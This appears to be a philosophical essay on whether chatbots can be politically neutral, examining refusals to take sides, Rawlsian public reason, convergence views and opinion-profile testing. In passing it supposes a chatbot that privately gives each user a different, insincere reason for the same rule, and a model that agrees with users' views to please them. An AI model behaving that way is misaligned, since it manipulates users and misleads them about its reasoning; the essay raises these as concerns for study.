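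Whether declining to answer favors a side depends on what it is compared with. Suppose half of a chatbot's users support a car ban, and shop owners who oppose it have paid for most of the advertising. A balanced summary would raise support to 54%, because many users have heard only the shop owners' case, and a one-sided essay against the ban would lower it to 47%. If the chatbot declines, support stays at 50%, which is four points lower than with the summary, three points higher than with the essay, and the same as with no chatbot at all.

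Refusing to write campaign material could also hurt either side more. Volunteers with no money would lose a free writer, while the shop owners could hire one. But if the shop owners had planned to use the chatbot to write thousands of personalised letters, the refusal would hurt them more. It is reasonable to suspect that inaction favours the stronger side, but that isn't always true, so it needs checking in each case.

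Fisher and colleagues give a better example, in which a refusal keeps members of a minority group from learning their rights. This plainly harms people who may have few other sources. But what rights the law gives someone is usually a factual question, and a model can answer it without taking a position on what the law ought to be. The example is a good reason for models that decline contested questions to still answer the factual questions related to them.

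A defender of abstention can also concede that it has uneven effects but argue that a uniform rule is still fair. Gerald Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, notes that philosophers regularly distinguish neutrality in the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its consequences. A company that never recommends a candidate in any race, for reasons unrelated to party, can be neutral in its reasons even if one party loses more votes as a result.

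This reply works for GPT-5.2's even refusals but not for a model that refuses one party's voters more often. It is also incomplete because "decline for everyone" and "summarise both cases for everyone" are both uniform rules. A developer who knows that the first rule helps the shop owners needs a reason besides uniformity to choose it, such as the risk of getting the summary wrong.

The Princeton audit suggests that concern about effects may have shaped ChatGPT's restraint. About a week after the election, 167 people asked similar questions in the past tense, such as whom they should have voted for if they cared most about the cost of living. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. That change would fit a rule against influencing an election better than a rule against expressing partisan views, because only the first would stop applying after the vote.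 But the researchers can't tell whether the date or the change of tense made the difference, and ChatGPT still named nobody in about 94% of the answers. The Democratic matches don't show a preference by themselves, because the result depends on which priorities people asked about.

For now, refusals to name a candidate directly affect fairly few people. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those wanted help deciding how to vote. That is about 3% of adults, which could still matter in a close race.

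### The judgment behind a refusal

Before a model can decline contested questions, someone has to decide which questions are contested. A developer that has its model decline to answer on the car ban but answer on the shape of the Earth has treated the first question as contested and the second as settled, whether through a written rule or through training examples.

People can object to this sorting without accusing the model of taking the other side. Someone who thinks abortion is obviously murder and someone who thinks it is obviously a right may both complain that a chatbot is wrong to treat the question as open. Most people would make the same complaint about Gemini's answer on Musk's memes and Hitler.

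Abstention is always a stance in this third sense, because it rests on a judgment that someone could reasonably ask the developer to defend. This is true even when it expresses no view on the question and helps neither side. Answering also rests on a judgment, either that the question is settled enough to answer or that the model is entitled to an opinion on it. So this argument doesn't make abstention worse than the alternatives, but developers need to justify declining too.

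One can defend the judgment by arguing that the question really is contested, or by arguing from a role. Judges keep quiet about their politics because both parties to a case need to trust them, and civil servants do so because they may have to serve the other party after the next election. These reasons are about the job, so a judge who has no doubts about abortion or taxes can still give them. One of the traits on which Anthropic has trained Claude is a role argument of this kind, covering subjects such as abortion and gun control: "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

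The best-known role argument for institutional silence is the *Kalven Report* (1967), which a faculty committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. wrote for the University of Chicago. The committee concluded that the university should stay neutral on political and social issues. According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, its reason was that a university cannot reach a collective position without inhibiting the dissent it depends on. In the committee's words, a university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic".

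That reasoning applies only partly to a chatbot. A university's silence leaves its professors free to speak, but the closest equivalent a chatbot has to professors is its users, who may want help arguing for or against the car ban. On this reading, the argument supports a model that withholds its own opinion and helps both sides argue theirs. It doesn't support a model that refuses to discuss the subject, which would be more like a university that forbade its professors to write about traffic.

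Role arguments also allow exceptions, and people disagree about what they are. The Kalven Report accepts that a university may have to speak when society threatens free inquiry itself. About forty years later, students wanted the University of Chicago to sell its investments in companies doing business in Sudan, because of the genocide in Darfur. Jamie Kalven wrote in the student newspaper that his father's report provided the framework for that debate. Keeping the investments required no statement from the university, but it was still a decision about what to do with its money. A chatbot that declines to recommend a candidate still makes smaller decisions of this kind, such as which sources to cite and which candidate to describe first.

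## Whether any set of opinions could be neutral under public reason

A developer whose model declines contested questions has to decide which questions count as contested. Political philosophers have worked on a similar problem for governments, which have to decide which moral and religious disagreements to keep out of the law. Their best-known answer is *public reason*, the requirement that people justify political power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If exactly one set of opinions met that requirement, testers could use it as a reference point and avoid the problems of using public opinion or quiz midpoints.

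### What public reason requires

John Rawls set out the idea of public reason in *Political Liberalism* and revised it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997). The later essay starts from *reasonable pluralism*, his term for lasting disagreement among people who reason well and accept fair terms of cooperation. He regards such disagreement as the normal result of free institutions, so a government can't expect more education or debate to end it.

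Rawls explains the disagreement by what he calls the *burdens of judgment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six: evidence is often complex and conflicting, people give the same considerations different weight, concepts are vague in hard cases, life experience affects how people assess evidence and values, different kinds of considerations support each side, and no institution can make room for every value. Two careful people could read the same traffic studies and disagree about a city-centre car ban because one has spent years driving a disabled parent to hospital.

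Comprehensive doctrines, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, cover the whole of life. *Political values* apply only to political institutions, and citizens can share them whatever else they believe. Rawls's examples include equal basic liberties, equality of opportunity and the common defence.

A secular argument is not necessarily a public one. Rawls treats a philosophical argument that homosexual relations are degrading the same way he treats a religious one, because both belong to moral doctrine rather than to the shared political values. People may still bring their doctrines into political debate if they also offer sufficient political reasons in due course.

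The requirement covers only two kinds of fundamental questions. *Constitutional essentials* include the structure of government, basic rights and liberties, and the rules on who may vote. *Matters of basic justice* include the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, Rawls lets citizens and legislators vote according to their comprehensive doctrines. A car ban in one city would probably fall outside both categories, so his version of public reason wouldn't restrict how people argue about it.

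Rawls's *criterion of reciprocity* requires people who propose terms of cooperation on fundamental questions to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because someone dominates or manipulates them. Rawls uses "reasonable" to describe people who offer fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgment.

Fisher and colleagues write that Rawls left "reasonable" vague on purpose. That is true of the borderline cases, but his two conditions already exclude many views. Fisher and colleagues also use "reasonable pluralism" for a technique in which a model presents every reasonable viewpoint. Rawls used the term for a fact about free societies, and that fact alone doesn't determine how a chatbot should write its answers.

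### Why a profile can't show that a model is neutral

Public reason is a standard for justifications, while opinion tests record conclusions. That difference supports a short argument:

1. Under public reason, anyone who takes a position on a fundamental question must support it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.
2. An opinion profile records a model's positions but not its reasons for them.
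3. The same position can rest on acceptable or unacceptable reasons.
4. Two models can therefore have identical profiles even though only one of them meets the standard.
5. So no opinion profile is enough to show that a model is neutral by the standard of public reason.

Two models might both give answers opposing a law against blasphemy, one on the grounds that citizens of every faith, and of none, should have the same freedom to speak, and the other on the grounds that there is no God to insult. A believer could accept the first reason but would have to give up her religion to accept the second. A questionnaire that recorded only their positions would score the two models the same.

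Rawls made a similar distinction about his own writing. Readers had taken a footnote in *Political Liberalism* as an argument for a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. He replied that the footnote did express his opinion, "but my opinion is not an argument".

Some philosophers would dispute the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes having a justification from presenting one. On this view, a law is legitimate if everyone has sufficient reason to endorse it, even if nobody has stated those reasons. Opposing the blasphemy law would then be acceptable whichever model did it, and a tester could check a model's conclusions without examining how it reached them.

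Requiring each opinion to have adequate support from public reasons wouldn't identify a neutral profile, because opposite conclusions can both pass. Rawls expects reasonable citizens to hold different conceptions of justice, and to disagree on particular issues even when they hold the same one. If a questionnaire had 20 yes/no questions, and public reasons adequately supported both answers to each, more than a million profiles (2 to the power of 20) would pass. One would take the left-wing side every time and another the right-wing side every time. A citizen could reasonably hold either of these profiles, even though they aren't neutral between left and right.

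A tester could also collect the model's reasons and have graders mark any that depend on a comprehensive doctrine. This would come closer to testing what Rawls cares about, although he also expects citizens to sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and it is unclear whether a model believes anything at all. The test would therefore assess the argument and not the model's sincerity, though that may be enough for users, who see only the argument.

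### What a profile can rule out

Public reason rules out some conclusions regardless of the reasons given for them. Rawls asks what reasons could both satisfy reciprocity and justify denying some people religious liberty, holding others as slaves or refusing women the vote, and he clearly thinks there are none. If a model consistently answers that members of a religious minority should lose the vote, a tester can conclude that it has failed without reading its reasoning. Opinion measurements can therefore show that a model violates public reason, though they can't show that it complies.

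The tester would still have to check whether the model gave that answer because it tends to agree with users. A model that opposed equal votes only when talking to someone who opposes them would still have failed, but its developer would need to correct its tendency to agree rather than a fixed opinion about minorities.

Public reason isn't neutral about equal citizenship. Rawls accepts that people who reject constitutional democracy will reject public reason too, and he doesn't look for terms that would satisfy them. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that the concept of political neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility.

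A model that follows public reason may therefore have to differ sharply from the public. If 70% of a country's people wanted to take the vote away from a religious minority, a model that always supported equal voting rights would do so 70 percentage points more often than the public. Its alignment score would be only 0.30, while a model that matched the public perfectly would recommend taking away the minority's vote in seven conversations out of ten. Public reason requires this skew, and training it away would make the model worse.

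### Votes, taxes and the moral status of a fetus

How much a model should leave open depends on the question. The table shows how Rawls's standard would apply to a chatbot for the general public, assuming it applies to chatbots at all.

| Question | What the model could state | What it could present | What it could leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should members of a religious minority have the vote? | Yes, on the same terms as other citizens | The arguments people have used for exclusion, with replies | Which voting system to use, and whether to reserve seats for minorities |
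| Should there be a wealth tax? | Who would pay, and any figures that experts accept | The cases for and against, including rival revenue estimates | Whether to adopt the tax |
| Does a fetus have the moral status of a person? | How a fetus develops, and what the law on abortion is | Religious and secular views of moral status | Which view is correct |

The most difficult argument against letting the religious minority vote would use political language, such as a claim that its members are loyal to a foreign power and that national security requires excluding them. Security is a political value, but an argument that appeals to it must still be one the excluded citizens could accept as free and equal. They have no reason to accept a rule that takes away every member's vote because of what a few might do. A model could give this reasoning along with its conclusion. It has no similar basis for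 settling whether proportional representation would serve the minority better, because reasonable citizens disagree about that.

A wealth tax is a matter of basic justice, so public reason applies, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt one. Supporters can argue that great fortunes give their owners too much political influence. Opponents can argue that the state shouldn't tax the same savings every year, or that the tax would discourage investment that benefits everyone. Citizens of any faith could weigh these arguments, but they couldn't all accept a claim that wealth corrupts the soul or that God rewards the faithful with riches.

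Disputed facts make the tax harder to discuss. Rawls asks citizens to rely on widely accepted facts and uncontroversial science, and to avoid elaborate, disputed economic theories. If some economists expect the tax to raise $10 billion and others expect $4 billion because rich people would move abroad, a model shouldn't base a verdict on either figure. But leaving both out would serve users badly. A rule about how citizens should justify their use of political power needn't restrict what a source of information reports.

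Public reason excludes some economic positions. Every conception of justice in Rawls's family includes measures that give all citizens adequate means to use their freedoms. Someone can accept those measures and oppose a wealth tax, but a strict libertarian who rejects all of them falls outside the family. Many people who think libertarianism is mistaken would hesitate to call it unreasonable in the same sense as denying people the vote. Libertarians would see a model that called it unreasonable in that sense as partisan, with some justification.

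Public reason may be unable to settle whether a fetus is a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics argue that public reason "runs out" on questions that depend on religious or metaphysical claims about personhood. Rawls tried to avoid such claims with a political conception of the person, which defines full and equal members of society as those who have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good (a view of what makes life worthwhile). *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) applies this conception to the question of whether an AI system could qualify as a person.

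A fetus can't exercise either power, but neither can a newborn. Both will normally develop the powers later, but whether that is enough is close to the original dispute, so the definition doesn't settle it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against requiring sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), because this would build a contested doctrine into a conception designed to avoid such doctrines. The same reasoning seems to count against a model that states as fact that a fetus becomes a person when it can first feel pain.

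The law on abortion is a separate question, and a legislature can't avoid it. Rawls holds that when public reason leads to a stand-off, citizens should vote for the ordering of political values they sincerely think most reasonable. If officials and citizens do this, the resulting law is legitimate, though not necessarily true or correct. Catholics who lose the vote may keep arguing against the right to abortion, and Rawls cites a cardinal who made such an argument in terms of public reason. A model could explain the political values each side argues from, such as women's equality and respect for human life, without taking a side.

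Legislators and judges have to reach a decision, but a chatbot usually doesn't. A questionnaire that forces a model to choose an answer about abortion puts it in a legislator's position.

### Moderate answers, median answers and no opinions

A model that always took the moderate position might support a small wealth tax, which is one reasonable view among several. It might favor letting a minority group vote in local elections but not national ones, which would still deny them equal citizenship. It might answer that a fetus gains moral status gradually during pregnancy. People who think full status begins at conception would reject that claim, and so would people who think it begins at birth.

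A moderate position has failed this standard in real politics too. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated slavery while competing for a seat in the US Senate. Douglas wanted the settlers in each territory to decide whether to allow it, which put him between Southerners who wanted federal protection for slavery and Republicans who wanted to stop its spread. Rawls holds that Lincoln's view was reasonable and Douglas's was not, because rejecting slavery secures the equal basic liberties. A model trained to find the midpoint of the positions of 1858 might well have adopted Douglas's.

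The population's median answer does no better in the invented country, where the median citizen would take away the minority's vote. A defender of the median could remove the unreasonable answers first and take the median of the rest. This would give an acceptable answer on voting, but on the wealth tax the model would advocate the view of whichever reasonable side had more supporters. Rawls lets majorities make law because a society needs some way to reach decisions, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot.

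Having no opinions works best on the question about the fetus and fairly well on the wealth tax. On voting, it means treating equal votes as an open question, although public reason settles it. This is a less serious failure than opposing equal votes, because a model that declines to answer isn't recommending that anyone lose their rights. But a model with no opinions doesn't positively meet the standard of public reason either, because it offers no justification for anyone to assess.

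Some philosophers suggest that when public reason gives no answer, a government could postpone the decision, look for an accommodation or choose at random. A lottery can fairly settle a dispute when everyone has to live with one result, but a chatbot that gave random answers about the moral status of the fetus would not settle the dispute over it.

The model that best fits Rawls's standard would therefore affirm equal citizenship, present the competing cases on taxation and leave the metaphysics of personhood open. It would give firm answers to only a few questions, so its score would depend heavily on how the tester coded the many answers without a position.

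### Different reasons for the same rule

Most philosophers of public reason hold a *consensus* view, on which a rule must be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could share. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend a *convergence* view, on which each person may accept a rule for different reasons. A hypothetical town closes its shops on Sundays. Christians support the rule because they consider Sunday holy, shop workers because they want the same day off as their friends, and small shopkeepers because they can't afford to staff a seventh day. A consensus theorist would look for a reason everyone could share, such as the value of a common day of rest, while a convergence theorist can accept the rule as long as each person's own reason is good enough.

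The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a general principle that covers both views. In plain words:

**A coercive law has a public justification if and only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it.**

Asking people whether they accept a rule doesn't establish whether they have sufficient reason to endorse it, which is what the principle concerns. Gaus points out that people can withhold their agreement out of obstinacy, selfishness or confusion. Convergence may seem to make acceptability easier to measure because people's reasons don't have to match. A tester could ignore those reasons and ask only whether people accept the rule, much as surveys ask opposing sides whether they approve of a model's answer.

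People can also accept something because they don't know enough about it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) notes that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. It concludes that an institution isn't necessarily legitimate just because the public believes it is.

Convergence theorists ask what people would accept if they reasoned better. Gaus imagines citizens who have done a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting points. A researcher could approximate this by giving a representative group accurate information and time to discuss it, then surveying them. The result would be better evidence than a quick poll, but someone would have to decide how much reasoning is enough.

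Joseph Raz and other critics see a dilemma in how much the theory should correct people's reasoning. With only a little correction, racists may be able to veto a law against discrimination. With a great deal, the law depends on the agreement of imaginary people who accept whatever is well founded, and their agreement adds nothing to the claim that the law is right.

The principle also requires everyone to have sufficient reason to accept a position, while surveys usually report averages. An answer that 70% of each side approved of would fail if even one dissenter had a good enough objection. Critics conclude that hardly any law could pass this test. Gaus replies that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule, not with their preferred rule. In this invented version of the car-ban dispute, everyone in each group ranks the options the same way and has good reasons for doing so.

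| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | Full ban | Weekend ban | Charge for driving in | No rule |
| Shop owners | Charge for driving in | Weekend ban | No rule | Full ban |
| Disabled drivers | Weekend ban | Charge for driving in | No rule | Full ban |

The full ban fails because shop owners and disabled drivers would rather have no rule. The weekend ban and the charge both pass because every group prefers them to no rule. A survey could collect rankings like these, so convergence makes acceptability partly measurable. But the theory doesn't determine which of the two passing rules to adopt. Gaus leaves that choice to the gradual evolution of social norms.

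To apply the method to a chatbot, a tester would need an equivalent of "no rule". The obvious candidate is a refusal to answer, so the tester would check whether people on every side have good reason to prefer the model's answer to a refusal. Many different answers would probably pass, and they could lean in different directions.

Consensus theorists object that separate private reasons don't add up to a shared justification. Rawls writes that giving justifications to one group after another, until everyone has one, doesn't give citizens a shared basis. Neufeld (2022) argues that citizens can govern themselves together (shared political autonomy) only if public reasons play a necessary role. Jonathan Quong adds that convergence allows people to be insincere, because they can offer others reasons they don't believe are good.

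Quong's worry is greater for chatbots, which talk to each user in private. A chatbot could tell the Christian that Sunday closing honours God and tell the shop worker that it limits the power of employers. Each might accept the rule without learning that the chatbot gave the other a different reason. Rawls allows an honest version of this, called *reasoning from conjecture*, in which people argue from someone else's doctrine but make clear that they aren't asserting it themselves. A chatbot could explain how someone who considers Sunday holy might support the rule, without claiming that Sunday is holy.

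### Does public reason apply to a company's chatbot?

Rawls applied public reason to judges, government officials, candidates for office, and citizens voting on fundamental questions. He excluded universities, churches and media of any kind. A private company's chatbot resembles a magazine more than a court. On this view, a Catholic publisher may sell a chatbot that argues from Catholic doctrine, and a socialist magazine may offer one that argues for abolishing private property.

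Fisher and colleagues respond that principles about the neutrality of the state also apply to private actors such as AI developers, but they give little argument for this. Stone and Mittelstadt argue more fully that anyone with power over other people's interests, whether a government or a company, needs a justification for having it. But they are writing about automated decisions in areas such as bail, jobs and welfare, and a chatbot that gives an opinion on taxes doesn't decide anything about the user. They also doubt that public reason can answer many of the questions these systems raise, and expect consent or democratic authorisation to suit some cases better.

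The scope objection is weaker when a government provides the chatbot. Britain ran a trial of GOV.UK Chat, which used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about government services. If it told users that a religious minority shouldn't vote, the state would be responsible for that answer in a way it isn't for a private company's product. A very popular private assistant is harder to classify. Its owner can't tax or imprison anyone but may reach more voters than most candidates. That reach is a good reason to worry about the company's power, but competition or disclosure might be a better remedy than public reason.

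Even if developers have a moral duty to follow public reason, that doesn't mean governments should enforce it. Rawls says that the citizen's duty is moral and that a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech. The philosopher Étienne Brown, in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), considers a law that bans the sale of chatbots unless their developers can show that they are politically unbiased and reflect diverse viewpoints. The law violates people's right to information if that right means the government should let them seek whatever information they want, but the right might require the law if it means the government should help citizens become well informed. Brown doesn't choose between these readings. On the second, the government would still need a way to show that a chatbot is unbiased, and an opinion profile can't show that by the standard of public reason.

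A company could also adopt public reason voluntarily as an editorial policy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true morality and build it into AI. One approach he considered was Rawls's *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different doctrines support the same political principles.

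In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue that the norms of good communication vary by domain, and they discuss science, democratic debate and creative exchange separately. A developer who accepted this argument could apply public reason when a user asks what the law should be, but not when a user asks for a monologue by a medieval bishop.

### Perfectionists and agonists

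*Perfectionists* such as Raz and Steven Wall think that the state should help people live good lives and need not stay neutral about what a good life is. A perfectionist government might subsidise orchestras and discourage gambling because it thinks music enriches lives and gambling tends to damage them. A perfectionist developer would have its model advise a user against spending every evening at an online casino, rather than present gambling as one lifestyle among many.

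Defenders of public reason often reply that governments coerce people and therefore owe them reasons they can accept. This reply is weaker for chatbots, whose advice users can ignore, so perfectionists may have a better case about chatbots than about laws. Their case is still harder to make for the questions on opinion tests. A chatbot can advise against heavy gambling based on a modest view of what is good for people, but telling users that a fetus has a soul, or that a good life requires national loyalty, would mean taking sides on matters that perfectionists themselves dispute.

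In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that Rawls makes a political decision about whom to exclude as unreasonable and presents it as a requirement of morality or reason. In her own view, *agonism*, conflict is a permanent part of democracy, and opponents should treat each other as adversaries instead of enemies. The exclusion of strict libertarians gives her argument some support, as does the asymmetry objection, a common criticism of public reason. The burdens of judgment cause disagreement about justice as well as religion, so it is unclear why citizens may appeal to controversial claims about justice but not about the good life.

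Quong answers that people who disagree about justice still have common ground that people with opposing religious doctrines lack. This is plausible when both sides value freedom and equality. It won't convince someone who rejects equal citizenship that the boundary is impartial, and Rawls doesn't expect such a person to be convinced. But placing a view outside the boundary doesn't in itself take away anyone's rights. People who hold it can still speak, vote and publish, and a model can still explain what they believe and why.

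Mouffe also accepts that a democracy has to exclude demands that would destroy its basic institutions, but she wants people to acknowledge that the exclusion is political and to be able to contest it. A developer could reject disenfranchising a minority on either her view or Rawls's. Her criticism gives the developer another reason to publish which positions the model treats as beyond debate, so that people who disagree can challenge them.
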